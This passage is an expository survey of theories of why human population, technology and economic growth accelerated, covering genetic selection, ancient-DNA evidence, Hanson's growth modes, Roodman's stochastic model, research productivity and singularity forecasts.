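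Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, describes a model that adds selection to Kremer's loop. He and his co-authors, Juerg Weber and Boris Baer, let "innovative potential" evolve. This covers any trait that leads people to produce useful ideas, from intelligence to a taste for risk. A larger population has more of the mutations that improve it. A simplified version has two equations:

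growth rate of technology = g·P

growth rate of g = m·P

The first is Kremer's equation. In the second, m is the rate at which each person contributes useful mutations. Both growth rates rise with population, but only the first also rises with g, because a more inventive person has more ideas but no more mutations. Suppose population and g grow equally fast at first. Once g has quadrupled, population grows four times as fast as g, so evolution then accounts for only a fifth of the acceleration. In the full model, too, this share falls almost to zero by the time population growth explodes.

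Past selection still matters in the model because it leaves people more inventive. If a change in climate cuts the population, growth in Kremer's version returns to what it was when the population was last that small. In Collins's version, people have become more inventive since then, so the population recovers faster.

The explanation is weak on why inventive people would leave more children. If neighbours can copy a better trap, they benefit from it as much as its inventor does. Collins admits that the first version of the model "handwaves" around this by supposing that inventors gain prestige or keep secrets. In a second version, inventive people are also better at using new technology, and the results are similar.

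### Parents who invest in fewer children

Two other accounts depend on which families left the most descendants. In 2002 Galor and Moav added one of them to the theory of schooling that Galor had developed with Weil. They assume that some parents prefer to invest more in each child, while others prefer to have more children. In a Malthusian economy, children who receive more investment earn more as adults and can afford to raise more surviving children of their own. The preference for investing in children therefore spreads, which speeds up technological change and starts the shift to schooling that the earlier theory describes. Once incomes have risen, most parents can afford a large family, and those who prefer many children again leave more descendants.

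Selection had enough time to do this. If such parents began as 1% of the population when farming started, 400 generations ago, an advantage of about 1.2% per generation would have raised their share to half by now. Galor and Moav noted that the preference could pass to children through upbringing as well as genes.

The economic historian Gregory Clark gave a more specific account in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He found from English wills written around 1600 that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. The number of good positions hardly grew, so many of the rich men's children had to take lower ones. Clark argued that they brought the habits that had made their parents rich, including patience and hard work. He cited as evidence rising literacy, falling violence and a decline in interest rates from about 10% in the thirteenth century to 4% or 5% in the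 eighteenth. He took the lower rates as a sign that people had become more willing to wait. He thought the habits had spread through culture and perhaps also through genes.

### How far selection can move a trait

Animal breeders use a short equation to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

response = heritability × selection

Selection is the difference in a trait between the average parent, counting each parent once for every surviving child, and the average member of the population. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in that trait that comes from genes whose effects add up. Response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

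If a trait has a heritability of 0.5 and selection on it is 0.05 standard deviations, its average rises by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 standard deviations per generation. (About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Selection would be this strong if, for example, people in the upper half of the trait raised 2.13 children on average and people in the lower half 1.87. The table shows the effect if this continues, with 25 years to a generation.

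| Time | Generations | Change in average (standard deviations) | People per 10,000 over two standard deviations above the original average | Over three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 228 | 14 |
| 50 years | 2 | 0.05 | 256 | 16 |
| 200 years | 8 | 0.2 | 359 | 26 |
| 1,000 years | 40 | 1.0 | 1,587 | 228 |

Fairly weak selection could therefore make people in 1800 noticeably different from people in 800. The effect is greatest at the extremes. If only people more than three standard deviations above the mean made important inventions, g could rise about 17-fold in a thousand years.

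But even on that generous assumption, g would not quite double over 200 years. In Jones's simulation, the number of new ideas per year rose 29-fold between 1500–1900 and the twentieth century. Japan's shift to manufactured exports took only about half a generation.

These figures rule out selection as the direct cause of sudden changes, but a slow genetic change could still trigger a fast economic one. In Galor and Moav's model, the preference for investing in children spreads gradually until technology improves fast enough to make schooling worthwhile for most families.

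Clark's account also fits within the equation's limits. Suppose that the average parent was 0.25 standard deviations richer than the average person, and that patience and wealth had a correlation of 0.2. If patience affected family size only through wealth, selection on patience would be 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, as in the table. Average patience would then rise by about 0.55 standard deviations from 1250 to 1800. But nobody has measured the heritability of patience in medieval England or its correlation with wealth, and a smaller value for either would give a smaller rise.

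### Is there a limit on information?

Some theorists have looked for a limit on how fast natural selection can change any trait. They measure the effect of selection in bits, where one bit is the result of a choice between two equally likely options. If half a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection eventually leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit.

If each couple has four children and only two survive to reproduce, selection keeps half the children. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that a species can therefore gain only about one bit of information per generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the same figure for mammals. Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 for species that reproduce sexually.

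The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex makes selection much faster. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. With 10,000 bits set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good ones and the standard deviation is 50. If the fitter half survives, its average is about 5,040. When the survivors mate, their genes mix in new combinations. This restores most of the variation, so selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. The gain per generation is roughly proportional to √G. Without sex, the descendants of a few individuals take over, variation runs out and the population gains only about one bit per generation.

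For a human genome with 100 million bits of information, MacKay's result would allow up to about 10,000 bits per generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, calls MacKay's model absurd because the effects of genes do not simply add up. If a cell needs a chain of chemical reactions and the enzyme for one of them fails, the whole chain fails, however good the other enzymes are. This objection is good when selection has to build a new organ, but weaker for a trait such as height, which many genes influence slightly and which breeders have long treated as roughly additive.

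*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proved a more general bound. The information a population can gain in a generation is at most proportional to its size multiplied by a measure of how much its members differ in fitness. Selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on many genes. In one simulation, 1,000 positions each held 0.09 bits, but together they shifted the trait far from its random value. Earlier calculations gave much stricter limits because they left out the role of chance in evolution. One bit per generation is therefore not a universal ceiling, although the 2022 paper also uses a different definition of information.

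Even the strict limit would not rule out Clark's account, because moving the average of a trait with a bell-shaped distribution by one standard deviation takes only about 0.7 bits on the measure used by Hledík and colleagues. The limit matters more for complicated new designs. At one bit per generation, two million years of human evolution could have added at most about 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design compared with what it inherited from earlier mammals.

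### Do tools change faster than bodies?

If culture changes much faster than genes, it is the more likely cause of a rapid acceleration. To test whether it does, Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the width of stone points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals.

The comparison depends on the length of time over which change is measured. If pots get thicker for fifty years and then return to their original thickness over the next fifty, an archaeologist would find rapid change within each half-century but no net change over the whole century. Perreault therefore estimated typical rates for intervals of the same length.

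| Interval | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Artefacts change only about one and a half times as fast as animal bodies when measured over a year, but almost six times as fast over a millennium. The gap is wider when time is measured in generations, because many of the animals breed much faster than people. However, Perreault's rates measure changes in size, such as the widening of an arrowhead, which are not necessarily improvements.

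His result also suggests that part of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record could come from how change is measured. Archaeologists usually measure older artefacts over longer intervals, which makes ancient technology appear to change more slowly than it did. This effect cannot explain the growth in world population, which increased by more between 1900 and 1990 than in all earlier history.

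Armand Leroi and his colleagues later got a seemingly opposite result. According to Scientific American, they compared pop music, cars, medical papers and nineteenth-century novels with Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail, and found generally similar rates of change. But biologists had studied these animals because they hoped to see evolution happen within decades, and the researchers treated the animals' rates of change as near the upper limit for living things. Finches and moths also have much shorter generations than people. The study shows that modern culture changes more slowly than many people think, but it doesn't show that human genes can change as fast.

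### What ancient DNA shows

Researchers can now infer past selection from ancient DNA as well as from the DNA of living people. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analyzed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether each gene variant had steadily become more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain. They estimated that the probability of selection was above 99% at 479 places in the genome. The favored variants at these places typically had an advantage of 0.86% per generation.

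These results support Hawks's claim that selection has been widespread since farming began, but give less support to his explanation that a larger supply of mutations caused it. At about a third of the places, selection favoured the older form of the gene. At another third, it favoured a mutation roughly ten times older than steady selection would allow, so the mutation must have existed long before it became so useful. At most a third of the cases look like new mutations that spread from the start. A larger supply of mutations therefore explains only a minority, and changes in how people lived probably explain more.

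Much of the selection concerned disease. The selected variants were several times more likely than comparable ones to affect blood, immunity or inflammation, and selection on these traits intensified in the Bronze Age. A follow-up study, *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*, examines this pattern. Akbari and colleagues found no such excess for psychiatric and nervous-system traits. They also estimated that steady selection in one direction caused only about 2% of all changes in the frequency of gene variants.

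There is less evidence from other regions. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) studied 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 clear signals of selection: 24 in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in South Asia or Africa. The differences mostly reflect how much data each region has. Even in Europe, the test had only about a 50% chance of detecting a variant with a 2% advantage. New variants had rarely replaced old ones completely. The clearest examples, such as genes for digesting milk and processing alcohol, relate to diet.

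Apparent signals of selection can also be wrong. According to the review *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, ancient DNA showed that an apparently strong signal in Native Americans, in genes that help the body process fats, was largely an artifact.

### Why scores for schooling are hard to interpret

The result most relevant to invention, and the easiest to misread, concerns a genetic score for schooling. The score adds up thousands of variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with years of education among people today. Akbari and colleagues found that the average score in West Eurasia rose by 0.63 standard deviations in ten thousand years. The scores for intelligence tests and household income rose by 0.74 and 1.12. Most of the increase in these scores happened before about 2,000 years ago, and selection on them has been close to zero since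 then.

These changes were too slow to be a good explanation for the industrial era. On average, the intelligence score rose by 0.002 standard deviations per generation, a twelfth of the pace in the breeder's example. At that rate it would rise by 0.015 standard deviations in 200 years. A change in the score also predicts a smaller change in ability. If a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in a trait, a difference of one standard deviation in the score predicts a difference of only about 0.3 standard deviations in the trait, even among the people for whom the score works best.

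A score can predict poorly in another period because the reasons people get schooling change. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that kept red-haired children out of school. Genes for red hair would predict poor reading there, without affecting anyone's ability to learn to read. Something less extreme happened in Estonia, where Kaili Rimfeld and colleagues (2018) found that genetic differences accounted for more of the variation in education after Soviet rule than during it. There were no schools or intelligence tests for most of the period that Akbari and colleagues studied, so selection must have acted on something else. The same variants are also strongly linked to body fat and diabetes. The researchers could not tell which trait mattered, and they found no sign of selection on brain volume.

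Scores also predict less well in other populations. Many of the variants in a score do nothing themselves but usually appear near one that does, and which variants appear together differs between populations. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues published a score that accounted for 11–13% of the variation in schooling among Americans of European ancestry but only 1.6% among African Americans. A score can also pick up differences in ancestry that happen to coincide with differences in wealth or education. When Akbari and colleagues studied height, the score seemed to show overwhelming evidence of selection, but that evidence disappeared when they corrected for ancestry.

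The schooling signal also appeared with weights from East Asian populations and, more weakly, with weights from comparisons within families, so it is probably not just an artifact of European ancestry. This does not show that genes made some populations richer than others. An income score measures which variants go with income in a particular society, where parents also pass on money, neighbourhoods and advice. North and South Koreans have much the same ancestry and lived in one country until 1945, but South Koreans now earn more than twenty times as much on average. Selection may also change direction. In Iceland, it lowered the schooling score over the past century, while technology advanced faster than ever.

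### Testing Clark's account

Critics of *A Farewell to Alms* questioned both its economics and its theory of inheritance. In a 2008 review, the economic historian Robert Allen disputed Clark's claim that living standards had stagnated until 1800. Allen's explanation of the Industrial Revolution is based on prices and requires no change in people's characters. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour was worth inventing in Britain before it was worth using elsewhere.

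Deirdre McCloskey, also an economic historian, objected that a family's advantages fade. If children keep half their parents' advantage, only a sixteenth remains after four generations. This is a good argument against a lasting elite but a weaker one against genetic change in the whole population. When a rich family's descendants marry poorer people, the family's genes stay in the population, and the population's average still rises by the amount the breeder's equation predicts. McCloskey's stronger point is that people can adopt values from books, neighbours and employers, so values can spread far faster than any family can grow.

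Demographers then checked whether the rich left more descendants. Nina Boberg-Fazlić, Paul Sharp and Jacob Weisdorf (2011) used parish records and found that richer English families had more children until the 1700s, mainly because the wives married younger. But family records leave out the unmarried and the childless, who were especially common among the elite. When David de la Croix, Eric Schneider and Weisdorf (2019) included them, the elite's advantage over the poor disappeared, and the middle classes had the most descendants.

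This weakens Clark's original claim about the richest families but supports a version closer to Galor and Moav's, since the middle classes invested heavily in their children's education. Galor and Marc Klemp found a similar pattern in Quebec between 1608 and 1800, where couples with moderate fertility had more descendants in the long run than the most fertile couples. Neither study shows that parents passed on the advantage through their genes, because parents who value education also teach their children to value it.

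Clark has since tried to separate genetic from cultural inheritance. In a 2023 study of more than 400,000 English people, he found that relatives' similarity in social status fell with their genetic distance, as a genetic model predicts if people marry partners of very similar status. But relatives who share fewer genes usually also share less money, upbringing and social contact. Cultural inheritance could therefore produce the same pattern, and family trees alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

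### When culture changes genes

Selection can also follow cultural change. Herders in Europe used milk for thousands of years before most adults could digest it easily. The gene variant that lets adults digest milk easily was useful only because people already kept dairy animals. Colbran and colleagues estimate that selection on it remained strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. In East Asia, selection strengthened between 150 and 100 generations ago on a gene that affects how the body processes alcohol.

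*Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility that the same is true of the brain, and that genetic changes were a consequence of cultural innovation rather than its cause. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich developed a theory of this kind. A brain that is good at learning from others needs a lot of energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. The benefits of such a brain outweigh its energy use only if other people know something useful. Once a group has fire, digging tools and ways to remove poisons from plants, a child who learns quickly is more likely to survive. Selection then favours better learners, who can maintain more techniques, which makes learning even more useful.

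In computer simulations that Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues published in 2018, brain size, group size and knowledge tended to rise together. Each kept increasing the others only under fairly narrow conditions, including that individuals copied one another accurately. This may help explain why only one lineage developed such elaborate technology. But the evidence is much less direct than for milk digestion, because nobody can measure how well people learned a million years ago.

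The theory allows genes and culture to matter on different timescales. According to Collins, the average volume of the human skull rose from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over the past million years, or 0.04% per thousand years. Selection over that period could have raised g a great deal. Collins also notes that brain size peaked about 30,000 years ago, long before farming or writing. Larger brains would have needed still more food and made birth more dangerous, but groups could keep adding to their knowledge by dividing it among more people and, eventually, by writing it down.

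## One smooth curve or a few jumps: what the growth record shows

The proposed causes worked at different speeds and times. If a single feedback loop, such as the one between population and invention, drove the whole acceleration, growth should have sped up smoothly as the world economy expanded, tracing a hyperbola. If the way people improved technology changed only a few times, growth should have stayed near one rate for long periods and then jumped to another, forming a series of exponentials. A hyperbola suggests that growth will keep speeding up, while a series of exponentials suggests that it could continue at today's rate until the next jump.

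### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes two million years of world output as a few growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. Hanson took De Long's estimates of gross world product, substituted newer population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and fitted a sum of exponential curves, one for each kind of economy. If hunting produces 1,000 units and doubles every 230,000 years, while farming produces one unit and doubles every 860 years, farming catches up after ten doublings, or 8,600 years. Total growth rises from 0.0004% a year at the start to 0.04% when the two are equal and 0.07% some 2,600 years later.

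The plain sum needed four curves, one of which Hanson found hard to interpret. He preferred a version with three curves and an extra number, a, for each transition:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy and y the new one. At a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A higher a makes the transition sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
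|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

He estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land, so farming replaced hunting quite abruptly. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

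Both versions had an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so both versions should fit more closely. The plain sum also cannot be literally true. If farming supported half of the world's roughly five million people in 4700 BC and had always doubled every 860 years, it would have supported less than one person before about 23,000 BC. Hanson suggests instead that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size.

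He tentatively suggests that industry differs from farming in how knowledge spreads. Farmers passed seeds and tools to their neighbours, whereas modern specialists exchange ideas with others in their subject wherever they live. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output at the start of that period took about a century to double. His model predicts a faster-growing sector like this inside a slow economy, but the match between the doubling times of science and industry is weak evidence. The two versions of his model put industry's doubling time at 6 and 15 years, and measures of science doubled every 10, 15 or 20 years depending on what people counted, so some pair was likely to match.

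Hanson then asked how fast a further mode might grow. In his preferred version, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these numbers would give the next mode a doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. But his June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years, and the abstract of a later draft mentions days. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects doubling every month or faster within a century or so. He also used growth modes in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI.

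A forecast based on two or three earlier transitions is unreliable, and the model's record is mixed. Given only the data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, but the preferred version predicted only 22-fold. Since then, the preferred version has been too high. Its equation implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000, which is 3.7% a year, or about 4.4% if new goods kept adding as much as De Long allowed for. The date of the next transition is even harder to predict. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

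### Roodman's curve with chance built in

David Roodman instead fitted a single accelerating curve to GWP since 10,000 BC. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), posted on arXiv in May 2026, he estimated the B in his rule, growth rate = s·y^B. His preferred value is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. For population alone, his estimate of B is about half of Kremer's.

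Roodman made chance part of the growth process, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a curve to the data and treated deviations from it as errors. Roodman ran his fitted model thousands of times from 10,000 BC. In one of the first twenty runs, output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not done so by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the runs, with a margin of error of 16 years.

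The result holds under several changes to the data. Extending the data back to one million BC moves the median date to 2041. Also using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves it to 2060. When Roodman raised or lowered all the past figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This last test is weaker than it appears because it shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, so it cannot show what would happen if growth had come in bursts.

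Roodman's own check on the model gives more reason for doubt. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its prediction with what happened. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a less technical account, reports that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while output since 1990 has been persistently low relative to them. The industrial revolution was too sudden, and recent growth has been too slow, to fit a smooth curve with this amount of randomness.

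Recent growth has been much slower than the curve implies. Ignoring random variation, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 grows at a yearly rate of 1/(0.55 × years left until 2047). That gives 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026, roughly twice or more the actual rate in the early 2000s.

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important when growth is very fast. People need time to adopt inventions, they change their behaviour when circumstances change, and the economy depends on a limited flow of energy and natural resources. When he added resources that production uses up, simulated output shot upward and then collapsed to zero.

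Roodman does conclude from the model that an economy whose growth depends on its own size is unstable. In one example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people double all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and each is twice as productive. With four times as much to invest, they can then triple all four, which multiplies output by nine. Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the economy. Roodman therefore thinks that steady growth needs explaining at least as much as acceleration does, and that his model is as consistent with a future collapse as with an explosion.

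### Why the early figures cannot settle it

Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that the data before about 1500 cannot distinguish a hyperbola from a long period of slow growth followed by one modern transition. When he fitted a rule like Roodman's to population up to 1700, the exponent could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both exponential growth and clear acceleration.

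Uncertainty about the world's population in AD 1 is enough on its own to change the answer. If it was 230 million, instead of Kremer's 170 million, population grew no faster in the next 1,500 years than in the ten millennia before.

Garfinkel also thinks farming and industrial economies differ too much for one equation to cover both. Before industry, most people worked the land, news and goods travelled no faster than horses and ships, and organized research hardly existed. He suspects growth in each era was irregular but had a rough ceiling, which rose when conditions changed.

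In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration with random ups and downs. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to be of much use, but argued that growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the records are better, and that three exponentials fit that period badly. They also have more adjustable numbers, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like two exponentials added together, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas gave population a one-off boost at its start.

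Regional data may be better evidence than world totals. Garfinkel collected studies that use radiocarbon dates to track population, and several show a burst of growth around the time intensive farming began in a region. If growth jumped at different times in different regions, the world total could rise smoothly even though no region's population did. But archaeologists may have chosen the dates for intensive farming because growth sped up then. Garfinkel puts the chance that the radiocarbon evidence is useless for this question at about one in three.

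Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes, but replied in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that a series of ever-faster modes would also lead to a singularity. Suppose each mode lasts for eight doublings and grows 100 times as fast as the one before. If the industrial mode doubles output every 15 years, it would last 120 years, the next mode 14 months, and the one after that four days. All the later modes together would take less than an hour and a half. Growth would avoid a singularity only if the jumps stopped or each new mode were no faster than the last.

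### A takeoff without a new cause

Even a clear jump would not prove that a new mechanism had appeared. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, explain the industrial revolution by a process that they think has been the same for at least 200,000 years. People tinker with the goods they have and sometimes combine them into new ones, as they combined gliders and engines to make aeroplanes. If M is the number of kinds of goods, then:

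new goods per period = P·(α₁·M + α₂·pairs + α₃·triples + α₄·fours)

P and the α's set the chance that an attempt produces something useful, which is lower for larger combinations. Ten goods can form 45 pairs and 210 sets of four, while a hundred can form 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four. Most combinations are worthless, but the number of combinations rises so fast that useful ones eventually become common.

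Once sets of four dominate, new goods arrive at a rate proportional to M⁴, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to M³. Each doubling then takes an eighth as long as the last. If the first takes 7,000 years, the second takes 875, the third 109 and the fourth 14, and all later doublings together take about two years. Anyone looking back would see millennia of near-stagnation and then a sudden break, although the process had not changed.

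In this model a takeoff is certain, and it happened in England largely by accident. Koppl and colleagues grant that rulers who seize new inventions discourage people from inventing, but in the model this lowers P and only delays the takeoff. The takeoff is certain partly because the equation assumes that people gain more techniques than they lose. If they can forget more than they invent, as the models of small groups and poor records allow, M may never reach the point of takeoff.

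The equation also gives population no effect on invention, so it doesn't explain why larger isolated regions should have had more advanced technology. The researchers set the parameters so that the simulation, starting from as few as 50 kinds of goods, would resemble world output since AD 1. This shows that recombination could produce a curve of the right shape, but many other models can too.

Recent history is harder to reconcile with new goods appearing in proportion to M⁴. In the idea equation, this relationship means a φ of 4, so growth should accelerate even with a fixed number of inventors. In rich countries, each generation since 1900 has had far more inventors than the last, but growth has not accelerated.

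### More researchers, no faster growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. The number of researchers has multiplied many times in the past century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in several industries, products and firms. In every case, effort had risen sharply and each researcher was contributing less to growth.

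Their best-known example is Moore's law, which holds that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), they found that research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8% a year. Chips kept improving at much the same rate, so research effort must have grown by about the same percentage each year.

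These figures give an estimate of φ. Technology grows at the rate g·N^λ·A^(φ−1). If that rate stays constant while N and A both grow, the gain from extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so:

φ = 1 − λ × (growth of research effort ÷ growth of technology)

Doubling every two years means continuous growth of about 35% a year. With λ at 1, φ is 1 − 6.8/35, or about 0.8. If researchers duplicate so much work that λ is 0.5, φ is about 0.9. Past discoveries still help chip designers a great deal, but not enough for a fixed staff to keep up the pace. At a φ of 0.8, with a fixed number of researchers, the doubling time would rise from two years to about eight by the time density had increased a thousandfold.

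The same formula gives a much lower φ for a whole economy, because productivity rises far more slowly than chip density. American productivity grew an average of 1.36% a year between 1947 and 2019. If research effort grew by 4% a year, φ would be about −2. The two estimates measure technology on different scales, so the gap between them matters less than the fact that both are below 1.

Growth in a Malthusian economy can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, so a φ below 1 is consistent with the ancient record. In the past century, rich countries have added researchers fast enough to sustain growth but not to accelerate it.

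### Has growth been exponential at all?

Bloom and colleagues measured research against a constant percentage rate of growth. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that this is the wrong standard. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who simulated the industrial revolution.) It finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, rises by about the same amount each year, not by the same percentage.

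If American productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has gained about 0.025 a year since. Growth was 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% by 1987, when productivity had doubled, and 1% by 2007. Economists have long puzzled over this slowdown. On this account, growth slowed only because the same yearly gain is a smaller share of a larger total.

The researchers used past data to forecast later productivity under both patterns. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's, and the additive model did better in most of the countries. In an earlier version, *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) checked whether luck could explain the American result by simulating 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential. The additive model won by as much as it did on the real data in only about 2% of them, or 4% of those in which growth happened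 to slow down. These results are fairly strong evidence against steady exponential growth since the Second World War, although Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a curve that bends upward less than an exponential one.

Over longer periods, the size of the yearly gain has jumped. In the United States it more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, as factories and homes adopted electricity and other new technologies. Using British income per person since 1500, Philippon found earlier jumps around 1650 and 1830. If he is right, modern growth accelerated in a few steps and slowed in percentage terms between them, which is closer to Garfinkel's account than to Roodman's. But neither paper explains why the steps occurred, and two or three steps give little basis for predicting when another might come.

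Jones and colleagues conclude that φ is close to zero because the yearly gain does not rise with the level of technology. That conclusion holds only if effective research effort stayed constant. If effort grew by 4% a year and λ is 1, an unchanged yearly gain implies a φ of about −3. They answer this kind of objection by saying that formal research is only a fraction of innovation and that records of it before the Second World War are poor.

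### Estimates of φ compared

| Source | What improves | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | World productivity since 10,000 BC | about 1.2 |
| Bloom and colleagues' chip figures | Components on a chip | 0.8 |
| Kremer | Technology, counting everyone as an inventor | 0.4 |
| Jones and colleagues | Productivity in 23 countries | about 0 |
| Formula above, research effort growing 4% a year | American productivity since 1947 | about −2 |

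Roodman's figure is the only one above 1, but its standard error is 0.18, so it is not clearly different from 1. He estimates it from very long-run data and concludes that ideas have not clearly become harder to find over that period, even if they have in the past fifty years.

Another possible explanation for the difference is that his model holds g fixed for twelve thousand years, so that only technology itself can change the productivity of investment in new technology. If writing, printing, cheap post and schools made people better at inventing, g rose along with A, and holding it constant attributes the whole improvement to φ. The modern estimates cover much shorter periods, in which g had less time to change, so they are a better guide to how far existing knowledge alone speeds up invention.

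## What made humans take off: the dispute in singularity theory

People who forecast a technological singularity disagree about the future partly because they disagree about why humans took off. Some credit the better brains that evolution gave us, and they expect a great deal from a machine that can improve its own intelligence. Others credit large populations, contact and stored knowledge, and they expect AI to speed up a process that already involves the whole world.

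### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil avoids choosing between these causes by treating the evolution of life and the growth of technology as one process. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each stage produces more capable methods, which help to produce the next stage sooner. DNA gave early life a way to record which designs worked. Much later, a species that could reason and had opposable thumbs began making tools, and change no longer depended on genetic evolution. He estimates that the first steps of life took billions of years and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands to emerge, while a major change took a century or two by AD 1000 and only a few years by 2001.

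The law contains two feedback loops. Better methods lead to still better ones, which alone gives exponential growth, like a φ of 1 in the idea equation. Success also attracts more money and people, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted 49 machines and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Whenever one kind of machine neared its limits, engineers moved on to another.

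He also estimated that progress in general was doubling its pace every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. That total is about right if we count each decade at its final pace. The first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. But if the pace doubles every twenty years, the century brings only about 900 years of progress, counted continuously. The forecast therefore depends on the doubling time, which depends on what counts as progress.

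Critics object that Kurzweil's milestones are hand-picked. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, calls the source of the data behind one of his charts "entirely obscure". Another chart uses a published list of milestones by Theodore Modis, which runs from the origin of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. Korotayev found that a simple formula fits that list almost perfectly (R² = 0.999):

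major changes per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This gives about one major change per thousand years in AD 29 and about one per century in 1829. The curve is a hyperbola, although Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently made a similar list, whose curve reaches infinity in 2027.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. In the formula, the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029. Anyone who lists events that are each about half as old as the one before, such as 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years ago, will get nearly the same curve. People easily make such lists because they know recent history in more detail and group distant events into long eras. A scholar who had chosen events this way in 1500 would have found a singularity at around 1500. Two scholars who choose events this way can also agree without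 having measured anything, so Panov's list adds little support. Korotayev thinks the pattern is real, but expects a long slowdown to begin in the late 2020s.

Even a sound list of steps would not explain why each came sooner than the last. Genes and techniques spread so differently that a single curve drawn through both gives no reason to expect AI to continue it.

### Yudkowsky's protected brain

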